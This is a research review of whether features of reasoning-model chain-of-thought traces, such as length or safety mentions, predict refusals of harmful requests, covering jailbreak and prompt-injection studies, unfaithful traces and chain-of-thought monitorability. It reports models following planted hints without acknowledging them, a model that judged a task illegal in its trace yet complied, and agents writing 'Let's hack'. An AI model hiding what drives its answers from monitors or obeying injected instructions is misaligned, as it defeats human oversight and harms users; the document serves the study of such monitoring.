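# Which features of reasoning traces predict safe final answers

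## Reasoning traces, safe answers and what it means to predict one from the other

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought, called the reasoning trace or trace, before it answers. The text after the trace, which the user receives, is the final answer. Developers train models to reason this way mostly because it improves their results in mathematics and programming. It could also help with safety, because a model that works through a dangerous request in writing leaves a text that people can check. Certain features of that text, such as its length or the mention of a rule, may go with safe final answers. It is an empirical question whether they do, and whether the link is strong and stable enough for monitoring. Most of the direct evidence concerns a single behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

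### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. After the user's prompt, a reasoning model produces an opening delimiter, a reasoning trace, a closing delimiter, and then the final answer. The same process generates both the trace and the answer, and the trace is part of the model's input when it generates the answer.

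Suppose a user asks how to open the lock on a neighbour's flat while the neighbour is on holiday. The trace might read: "The user wants to get into a flat that belongs to somebody else. That could be burglary. Wait, perhaps they are feeding the cat and have lost the key. Even so, my guidelines rule out help with breaking in, so I should decline and suggest the landlord." The final answer might be: "I can't help with opening the lock on someone else's home. If you have lost a key your neighbour gave you, the landlord may be able to reach them and let you in." A marker is any feature that a reader or a program can identify in the text of a trace. The markers here include the mention of a harm ("burglary"), a hedge ("perhaps"), a self-correction ("Wait") and an appeal to a rule ("my guidelines").

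A chat model without a trace has to decide whether to refuse at the boundary between prompt and reply, because the opening words of the reply either refuse or comply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) points out that a reasoning model could decide in the transition from prompt to trace, at any point within the trace, or in the transition from trace to answer. The answer can also contradict the trace. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) includes a case in which an open-weight model wrote in its trace that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions anyway. The judge usually sees only the final answer, not the trace, because the answer is what reaches the user.

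### What counts as a safe answer

Researchers begin with a set of harmful prompts. Chan and colleagues, for instance, took 313, 450 and 200 of them from three public benchmarks. The model answers each one and a judge, human or automatic, decides whether it complied. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a response R and a prompt P and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attack success rate is then the average of J over the n prompts:

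attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

They distinguish J from the criterion researchers care about, which would be something like an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy. J only approximates that criterion. In most studies of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training), a safe answer means a refusal, but Chouldechova and colleagues note that this definition is increasingly disputed.

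The crudest judge is a list of refusal phrases. Such lists work poorly on soft refusals, partial help, or compliance that opens with a safety warning, so *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of more than seven million responses, uses two language models as judges instead. Other judges give graded scores. The evaluator from the benchmark *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* rates how much useful information a response gives to a forbidden prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, so a vague or garbled reply scores low even if the model did not refuse. Turning these scores into yes-or-no labels requires a cutoff, which Chan and colleagues set at 0.5. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) have four safety classifiers vote, and when they need a yes-or-no label, they count an answer as a refusal if at least three agree.

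The measured attack success rate depends on the choice of judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight common judges to the same 1,040 responses, produced by two Llama models under one automated attack. For the newer model, the attack success rate was 1.9% by one classifier, 7.7% by another and 5.0% by a human annotator's labels. The first classifier rated the older model as more vulnerable than the newer one, and the second reversed that order. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, but the 112 they split over included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful. Some of the splits came from plain errors, such as one classifier flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

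*Chain of Risk* (2026) provides more reassuring evidence. In a check of 80 examples, the severity scores of two language models correlated with human scores at 0.82 for final answers, slightly above the 0.78 between one person and another. Automatic labels therefore seem usable, but a marker that appears to predict unsafe answers may partly predict what a particular judge flags.

### Why harmful prompts are not enough

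A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A full test therefore adds harmless prompts, preferably ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux machine, and measures the over-refusal rate, the share of them that the model refuses. *OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues, contains 80,000 such prompts. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to detect models that achieve a low over-refusal rate by answering everything.

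A model that complies with fewer harmful prompts than another may also refuse more harmless ones. Ri and colleagues used 2,500 deliberately difficult harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused 6.0% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 26.5% of the harmful prompts but refused 44.9% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B's lead on the harmful prompts may therefore come partly from a general reluctance to answer, not only from better judgement.

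Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, offers a way to separate the two. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treat the refusal of a harmful prompt as a hit and the refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm. With H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve, they compute

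d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here d′ measures how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, and c measures how much it takes to make the model refuse, so a model with a lower c refuses more readily. If one model refuses 84% of harmful prompts and 16% of harmless ones, and a second refuses 98% and 50%, both have a d′ of about 2. The second model's attack success rate is 2% instead of 16%, entirely because it refuses more prompts of both kinds.

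This is apparently what many safety instructions do in practice. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompt, the instructions given before the user's request, across 13 models. The wording had a large and consistent effect on c and a much smaller, less consistent effect on d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, although the three proprietary models were tested on at most 30 requests each here. The same doubt applies to markers. Traces that dwell on danger may precede refusals of harmless requests as often as refusals of harmful ones, yet dwelling on danger would look like a sign of safety in a study that used only harmful prompts.

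### Measures, probes and resampling

The task is to predict from the prompt and the trace whether the final answer will be safe. A text monitor, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, does this by reading the trace. Three measures of success recur in the literature.

- AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliance, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking.
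- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of safe answers that the predictor gets right and the share of unsafe answers that it gets right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the cases that the predictor picks out belong to the class it is looking for) and recall (how many of that class it finds).

Plain accuracy is a poor guide because one class is often much larger than the other. In the data of Chan and colleagues, up to 75% of the answers are unsafe. At that proportion, a predictor that labels every answer "unsafe" has 75% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Its F1 is zero if "safe" is the positive class, as it is for Chan and colleagues, and 0.86 if "unsafe" is. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead uses F1 to score the model's own refusals, where refusing harmful requests raises recall and refusing harmless ones lowers precision.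 The two papers' F1 figures are therefore not comparable. A predictor can also do well on all three measures and still raise mostly false alarms where unsafe answers are rare.

An activation probe, or probe, is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations instead of on its words. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes while it produces text. Chan and colleagues record the activations at the last token of each sentence in the trace, compress them to 50 values, and fit a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum with a cutoff. If a probe predicts well, information about the outcome is present in the model at that point, but the model may not use it.

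Resampling tests how far the outcome is already fixed at a given point in a trace. The researcher cuts the trace there, lets the model continue many times, and counts the outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut after each sentence and generate ten continuations from each cut, each with new reasoning and a new answer. Chan and colleagues also cut after each sentence, but have the model answer immediately, which shows what it would have answered had it stopped reasoning there. An outcome is locked at a given point if nearly all continuations from that point end the same way. Ri and colleagues set the threshold at 95%.

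### Three claims about a marker

"Longer traces go with safer answers" can mean at least three things, each needing different evidence. The across-prompt claim is that among traces collected from many prompts, the long ones precede safe answers more often. The narrower same-prompt claim is that when a model answers one prompt several times, its longer traces are the ones that end in safe answers. The causal claim is that length itself helps produce the safe answer, so making the model write more would make it safer.

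The across-prompt claim is the easiest to test, but it is also the easiest to misread because prompts differ in difficulty, which can affect both the trace and the answer. For example, a hypothetical set of 200 traces might include 100 from easy prompts, which the model usually answers safely, and 100 from hard prompts, such as harmful requests inside a plausible cover story.

| Prompts | Short traces | Safe after a short trace | Long traces | Safe after a long trace |
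|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

Longer traces are safer than short ones by five points on easy prompts and by ten points on hard prompts, but they are less safe by 21 points in the bottom row, which pools both kinds of prompt. This happens because four in five short traces come from easy prompts and four in five long traces come from hard ones, so the pooled comparison is mostly between easy and hard prompts. If short and long traces each came half from easy prompts and half from hard ones, the short traces would be safe 65% of the time and the long traces 72.5%.

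Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a trend across groups disappears or reverses within each group. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examines whether a model's confidence in its answer correlates with the faithfulness of its trace, meaning how far the trace reflects what produced the answer. The correlation was −0.97 across language averages but −0.01 within each language.

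Difficulty is a likely confounder for length in particular. In mathematics, *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that responses grow longer as problems get harder, and harder problems also produce more errors, so long traces will tend to accompany wrong answers whether or not length causes the errors. Safety prompts may not follow this pattern, but a study that pools easy and hard prompts cannot show whether they do. This may not matter much for a monitor as long as the mix of prompts stays the same, since a marker that only tracks difficulty still carries some information. If the mix changes, the marker's correlation with safe answers can reverse. In either case, a monitor might do as well by looking at the prompt.

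Testing the same-prompt claim avoids this problem because every trace compared starts from the same request. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics and science in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*. They generated 16 traces per question, subtracted the question's average length and correctness from each trace's values, and correlated the differences. They had to drop every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because correctness did not vary on those questions. A safety study would lose the prompts that a model always refuses in the same way, so its same-prompt result would apply mainly to borderline requests. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), which also compares lengths within a question, found that length mattered mainly for questions the model could solve some of the time.

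Even if a marker reliably correlates with safe answers among traces from the same prompt, it may not cause them. These traces diverge through chance in the choice of tokens, and an early sentence may tilt the model towards refusal. That tilt could lead the model both to cite a rule and to refuse, without the rule contributing to the refusal. Testing for causation requires changing the marker and checking whether the answer changes. Feng and colleagues took traces that had led to wrong answers, removed a line of reasoning that the model had tried and abandoned, and let the model continue. DeepSeek's R1 model reached the right answer in 29.4% of continuations when the first abandoned line was removed, compared with 20.9% when it was left in.

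They also present a second experiment as causal evidence. They generated 64 candidates per question and selected the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, which also improved accuracy. But selection didn't alter any of the traces, so on a stricter reading the experiment supports only the same-prompt claim.

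## Three views of what a trace reveals about the answer

Researchers disagree about how a trace relates to the answer that follows it. On the deliberation view, the model uses the trace to work out whether it should help. On the performance view, the trace mostly puts into words a decision the model has already made. On the partial-evidence view, a reader can learn something useful about the answer from the trace, even if the trace omits much of what produced that answer. These views lead to different expectations about which features of a trace should predict a safe answer, although some researchers hold parts of more than one view.

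### The trace as deliberation

A model that writes before it answers can recall its principles and check a planned answer against them. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a training method on this idea, deliberative alignment, in which models learn the text of safety specifications and practise reasoning about them. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes traces in which the model reflects on the prompt, identifies the relevant policy passages and drafts a safer response. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method starts from the observation that stronger reasoning models give safer responses when they have the policy to work from.

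Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare a model applying a safety policy to a judge applying the law, and suggest that such judges do better with more time to think. They let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked span of text, which the attacker used to try to make it answer 42. In many tasks of this kind, where the rule was clear and the right answer easy to check, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Results for harmful requests were mixed. Even human evaluators often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy, and in some settings an automated attacker kept finding loopholes no matter how much the model reasoned.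 More reasoning may therefore help a model apply a clear policy, but it does not resolve ambiguity in the policy itself.

In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a more specific account of refusals. Each safety judgement in a trace, such as a sentence noting that bomb-making is harmful, can steer the answer towards refusal. One such sentence may be enough for a plain request but not for a request inside an elaborate story or coding task. Their simplified mathematical model treats a prompt as an average of one harmful concept and k harmless ones, and they prove that the number of safety judgements needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k.

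They also measured the share of safety-related sentences in each trace from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. On the simplest jailbreaks in one benchmark, the share was 55.1% in traces that ended in refusal and 27.2% in traces that ended in compliance. On the most complex jailbreaks, the shares were 24.8% and 6.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 9% to 58%. These results fit the deliberation view, but the decision to comply could also explain the lower share in compliant traces. Once a model has decided to comply, it goes on to plan the harmful task, and the extra text lowers the share.

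If the deliberation view is right, traces with recalled rules, safety analysis or self-corrections should end in safe answers more often than traces without them, even when the prompt is the same. Inserting such text into a trace should make the answer safer, especially for disguised requests. It should not cause many more refusals of harmless prompts, because a model that checks its plan properly would also identify harmless requests.

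### The trace as performance

Text can look like deliberation without affecting the answer. Ri and colleagues describe thinking about safety as closer to completing a prefix than to revising a decision. In the four open-weight models they studied, a probe could largely predict refusal from the first token of the trace, and 71% to 92% of the changes of stance within traces had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The changes that did affect the answer usually moved it in the direction the text suggested. Defences meant to encourage safety reasoning mostly made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The researchers acknowledge that some prompts are clear enough to need no deliberation.

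*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many traces are unfaithful. It calls a trace faithful only if its steps affect the conclusion, the conclusion depends on those steps, no critical cause is missing, and the reasoning is sound. The paper argues that many traces fail this standard even though it doesn't require them to describe every internal computation.

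Part of their explanation is that a model computes many things in parallel but writes one word at a time. They cite Lindsey and colleagues, who examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A model may also have several routes to the same conclusion, so deleting a step from a trace often doesn't change the answer. Deleting a rule cited before a refusal may likewise leave the refusal unchanged.

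On the performance view, markers might still correlate with safe answers without causing them. But nothing guarantees that the text and the answer will keep matching, so the correlation could disappear with a new model or a new kind of prompt.

### Hints that the trace does not mention

The best-known evidence that traces omit important causes comes from experiments with planted hints. Researchers typically ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they infer that the hint influenced it and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

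Turpin and colleagues introduced an early version in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which predate reasoning models but wrote out their reasoning on request. They arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

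Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Traces that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did.

Later results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and obtained 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The overall rate also depended on the classifier, at 69.7% with one and 82.6% with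 another. The models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given the same answer before. Traces may therefore mention an obvious breach of rules more often than a subtle social pressure.

In the newest replication, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts, and added a hint in a tag beside each question that pointed to a wrong answer. Every model chose that answer more often with the hint than without it. They measured silent influence as the rate at which a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, minus the rate at which it chose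 the same answer without the hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

How a model receives information also affects what its trace reveals. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models tailor their answers to a person's preferences, such as political views, and whether the traces record the decision to do so. In all 15 open-weight models, traces recorded this decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it appeared in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Agents get much of their information through tools, so their traces may be less informative than those of chat models.

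*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual reading of hint experiments, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous. Hint experiments also differ from refusals, because a hint is a small influence beside the question, whereas the harm in a plainly harmful request is the main thing the model has to react to. A model that omits hints might still report harms reliably, but only experiments on harmful requests can establish whether it does.

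### Correct answers after invalid reasoning

A trace may discuss the right subject without justifying the answer. This is hard to measure in ordinary prose, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. One problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of each kind of organ in a manatee, and the model must calculate the number of organs in the marsh. The program checks whether the steps are readable, the arithmetic is right and each step uses the quantities the problem requires.

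Small models, about the size of GPT-2, were trained only on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, the main model answered 98.8% correctly, and 0.5% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. With 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. About half of those invalid traces had no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. For example, a step might use the number of manatees where it should use the number of salivary glands. If both are 21, the total is still right.

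The researchers also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces from other problems still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. The irrelevant text apparently didn't help, since a model trained without traces scored 88%. Another model was trained on traces with the words scrambled in the first 30% of each trace's sentences. It scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model trained without traces, even though none of its own traces was valid. A trace can therefore help a model produce an answer without being a valid argument for it.

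Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating from such small models to frontier systems, and they did not test faithfulness. Their result still suggests a risk for safety markers. A model could refuse correctly after reasoning that does not support the refusal, and this could happen more often on prompts unlike its training data. Jailbreaks are often such prompts, because attackers look for requests that safety training did not cover.

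### The trace as partial evidence

An incomplete trace can still help a monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point to misbehaving models that wrote sentences such as "Let's hack" or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor can act on such a sentence without a full account of the computation behind it. Barez and colleagues also support using traces for monitoring, but they object to treating a trace as an explanation without further checks.

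Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity to think out loud from its need to do so. The need comes from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information can move up the stack but not back down. To feed a result from a high layer back into the lower layers, the model has to write a token and read it back in. It must therefore use the text as working memory for any calculation with too many successive steps for one pass. People can usually read this text because models learn to write from human language, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that it will be readable.

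Emmons and colleagues tested this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished traces that rationalise an answer the model already has from traces that carry out the computation needed to reach it. Using Google's Gemini models, they compared a simple hint with one that the model had to calculate. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test with hints such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which points to option C.

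With these complex hints, silent influence fell close to zero for most of the 11 models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hints fairly often, but its traces almost always showed the calculation. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 percentage points, although it received a different type of complex hint. These results support the argument from necessity, but Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether models ignored a hint because they were unable to decode it silently or because explicit reasoning made them less likely to use it.

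They also measured the trace's necessity directly, by subtracting a model's accuracy at decoding a hint without a trace from its accuracy with one. For hints that required multiplying large numbers, the difference was at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8 but between 0.44 and 0.56 for GPT-5.5, so how much written reasoning a task requires can depend on the model. Models usually wrote out the calculation even when they could have decoded the hint without a trace. This is encouraging for monitoring, but training could remove the habit because the task does not require it.

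Refusing a plainly harmful request probably takes little written reasoning. Chat models refuse such requests without a trace, so they must often recognise the harm while processing the prompt. The argument from necessity therefore does not show that a trace contains the real reasons for such a refusal. Any markers of the refusal in the trace depend on the model's propensity to think out loud.

Written reasoning may matter more when a request is in cipher or spread across several steps, because the model has to reconstruct the request before judging it. The model may also need written reasoning to carry out a difficult harmful request, such as planning a sophisticated cyberattack. In that case, the trace could be more useful for detecting an unsafe answer than for explaining a safe one. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning. They warn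 that when a task does not require a trace, a harmless-looking one is not strong evidence of safety, although monitoring can still catch some misbehaviour.

### Where the views part

For refusals, the views lead to different answers to three questions that experiments can test.

| Question | Deliberation | Performance | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a marker show? | A step towards the decision | How the model presents a decision it has already made | Some information about the answer, most reliably when the task requires written reasoning |
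| When is the outcome fixed? | During the trace | Before the trace or near its start | Early for plain requests, possibly later for difficult ones |
| Does adding markers add safety? | Yes, with few extra refusals of harmless prompts | Little, apart from making the model refuse more of everything | Not necessarily, and training for markers could make them less informative |

Deliberation would make answers safer even if nobody read the trace, but partial evidence is useful only to someone who can read it. The final answer is a poor substitute for the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint and the final answer did not, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. These counts are based on keywords, so they don't show whether the trace stated that the hint influenced the answer. But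 a user who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the mentions in the traces.

Wider access could also change the traces. Korbak and colleagues worry that showing traces to users would pressure developers to train models to write traces that look safe, but they don't recommend for or against it. Telling a model that someone will monitor its reasoning seems to have less effect. When Gema and colleagues did this, the gap in unrecorded tailoring between user messages and tool results changed by no more than 7 percentage points in any model.

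## Does a longer trace go with a safer answer?

Length is the easiest marker to measure, because a program only has to count tokens. Published results conflict on whether a model that reasons for longer judges requests better, as the deliberation view holds. More reasoning made some models harder to attack, left others unchanged and made others more compliant. The results conflict partly because researchers set the length of the trace in some experiments, while in others the model chose it, so the difficulty of the prompt could affect both the length and the answer.

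### When researchers set the amount of reasoning

The most favourable results come from Zaremba and colleagues, who tested o1-preview and o1-mini in January 2025. Besides the mathematics tasks, they tried 35 known jailbreaks on 60 prompts that broke OpenAI's content policies. For each prompt they averaged the lowest tenth of the safety scores, which approximates an attacker who already knows the most effective jailbreaks. This average rose almost steadily as the models reasoned more.

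They also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with no steady trend in between (16.8, 15.6 and 15.9). The researchers then reused the successful prompts at the other levels. The prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level, 21% at the third and 19% at the highest, so most of the drop came by the third level. These figures don't measure whether the model also refused more harmless requests.

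The automated attacker that succeeded at every level of reasoning could reword a request up to 25 times. It soon found wordings with no visible harmful intent, such as a general question about online privacy. Answering that question might not break any policy, but the grader compared the answer with the original harmful request and could still count it as a successful attack. The lack of improvement with more reasoning may therefore be due more to the grading than to the reasoning itself.

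Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models with budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its budget, they cut it off and prompted the model for its final answer. When a model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it reasoning. They used three tasks:

- In prompt injection, a document contains an instruction that the model should ignore. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, ignored about 35% of these instructions at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest.
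- In prompt extraction, a user tries to obtain a secret from the system prompt. The same model protected the secret in about 60% of cases at the smallest budget and 80% at the largest.
- For plainly harmful requests, the refusal rate hardly moved. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them across the whole range.

The prompts in the first two tasks stated the rule, so a model allowed to reason longer could find and apply it. The harmful requests came with no such rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of these requests limits how much extra reasoning can help. Their results therefore extend the o1 findings to open-weight models for tasks with clear rules, but not for refusals.

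Shortening the trace can even make refusals more common. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* reports an experiment on three smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The researchers lowered the cap on trace length from 1,024 tokens to single digits. On the StrongREJECT prompts, the attack success rate fell steadily as the cap fell. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts, it stayed high down to a cap of 32 tokens and dropped only when the trace was almost gone. One sentence in the paper describes longer traces as safer, but the plotted results and the rest of the discussion show the opposite.

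Ri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they cut traces at fixed fractions of their natural length and had the model answer from there. In three of their four models, seeing more of the trace tended to make the model comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both. They also kept the models from ending their traces at the natural stopping point, but the extra reasoning changed little.

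These results are easier to reconcile if the first few dozen tokens matter more than the rest. The smallest budget that Wu and colleagues tried, 100 tokens, is past the point where attack success on WildJailbreak levelled off in the DeepSeek models, so their experiment could have missed the change. The steady fall on StrongREJECT fits this explanation less well, since it began at much longer traces.

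A very short trace can also produce a safe result because the model cannot do what the attacker wants. Zaremba and colleagues saw this in mathematics. When the attacker tried to make the model output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, then failed again as it increased further. The researchers think the model at first reasoned too little to follow the attacker's pattern. A safety study that varies length should therefore separate refusals from failed attempts to comply.

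### Turning the trace on and off

Some models can answer with or without a trace. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each prompt in each mode and labelled the prompt by whether most of the answers refused. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes. With a trace, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt. This conclusion held when the researchers counted any change in a prompt's refusal rate, even if the majority stayed the same, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

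Reasoning seems to have changed how readily the models refuse (c in signal detection theory) more than how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones (d′). Ri and colleagues calculated neither quantity, but a gain in d′ should have let the models improve on both kinds of prompt at once.

The DeepSeek-R1 models changed much more. Turning the trace off cut the 7-billion-parameter version's attack success rate from 70.9% to 3.1% on StrongREJECT and from 79.6% to 24.8% on WildJailbreak. The 14-billion-parameter version's rates fell from 53.7% to 0.5% and from 66.8% to 14.5%. But the smaller model's score on a mathematics competition also fell, from 50.0% to 19.3%. The comparison covered mathematics, science and programming but no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of the safety gain could come from a general reluctance to answer.

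Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, compared nine models under four kinds of jailbreak and also found that reasoning usually raised the attack success rate. For Qwen3-8B under one attack, the rate rose from 22.9% without a trace to 40.2% with one. But it sometimes fell, as it did for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, from 75.6% to 55.2% under another attack on the same benchmark. The comparisons for DeepSeek are weaker than those for Qwen3 because DeepSeek's distilled models always produce a trace, so Yang compared them with instruction-tuned models from Alibaba and Meta. Any difference could come from those models' safety training instead of the missing trace.

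### When the model chooses the length

Yang also plotted the length of each trace against whether the response was harmful. In all three groups of models, harmful responses had longer traces. This supports only the across-prompt claim, because the plots pool responses to different prompts. Yang gives no correlation coefficient for the plots, so the strength of the link is unclear.

Another problem is that Yang's judges, which were language models, probably read the traces as well as the final answers, since their instructions included an example of a harmful answer with its trace attached. A longer trace would then have given them more text in which to find something harmful.

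When Wu and colleagues scored the traces instead of the final answers, longer reasoning appeared less safe. By this measure, one of the DeepSeek-R1 models resisted about 90% of prompt injections with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but less than 20% with a budget of 16,000. For harmful requests, the share of traces free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the budget grew.

They give a simple argument for why this should happen. Suppose that every new token has at least a probability p of being harmful, given that no earlier token was. The probability that a trace of L tokens contains at least one harmful token is then

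P ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.0001, this lower bound is about 1% after 100 tokens and about 80% after 16,000. Real traces are less regular, and a model that has settled on refusing may have almost no further risk of producing harmful text. But continuing a trace can never remove harmful text that is already there. Such text is a problem wherever attackers can read traces, as they can with open-weight models. Final answers do not necessarily become less safe as traces get longer, and in the same experiments they did not.

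Zaremba and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of natural trace lengths. They fixed the level of reasoning they requested from the o1 models and measured how much the models actually used. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases near the median. Requesting more reasoning still made the models safer on average.

The researchers suspect that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, and note that an attacker could cause this deliberately. Difficult cases could also have led to both the long traces and the successful attacks. The comparison is between different cases, so it cannot separate these explanations. None of these results tests the same-prompt claim.

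Unusually short reasoning can be a warning sign too. A prompt that made the o1 models reason less raised the attack success rate, much more for o1-mini than for o1-preview. A rule that longer traces are safer, or that shorter ones are, would therefore miss some attacks on these models.

### Difficulty and what the extra text is about

Harder prompts can produce both longer traces and more unsafe answers, as in the invented example of easy and hard prompts. Wei and colleagues provide real data of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. One of their two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench, contains harmful requests with and without an added attack. The other, StrataSword, sorts jailbreaks into three levels: explicit requests, indirect requests such as role play, and requests that involve complex material such as code or ciphers. They measured the length of each trace as well as the share of safety text.

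| Prompts | Average trace, in tokens | Safety text when the model refused | Safety text when it complied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 36.8% | 17.6% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, with attack | 743 | 27.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

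From the first StrataSword level to the third, the average trace nearly triples in length and attacks succeed far more often. Across the three levels combined, longer traces would probably go with less safe answers, but the complexity of the prompts could explain the whole trend. The table does not give separate lengths for refusals and compliant answers, so it cannot show whether longer traces go with safer or less safe answers within a level.

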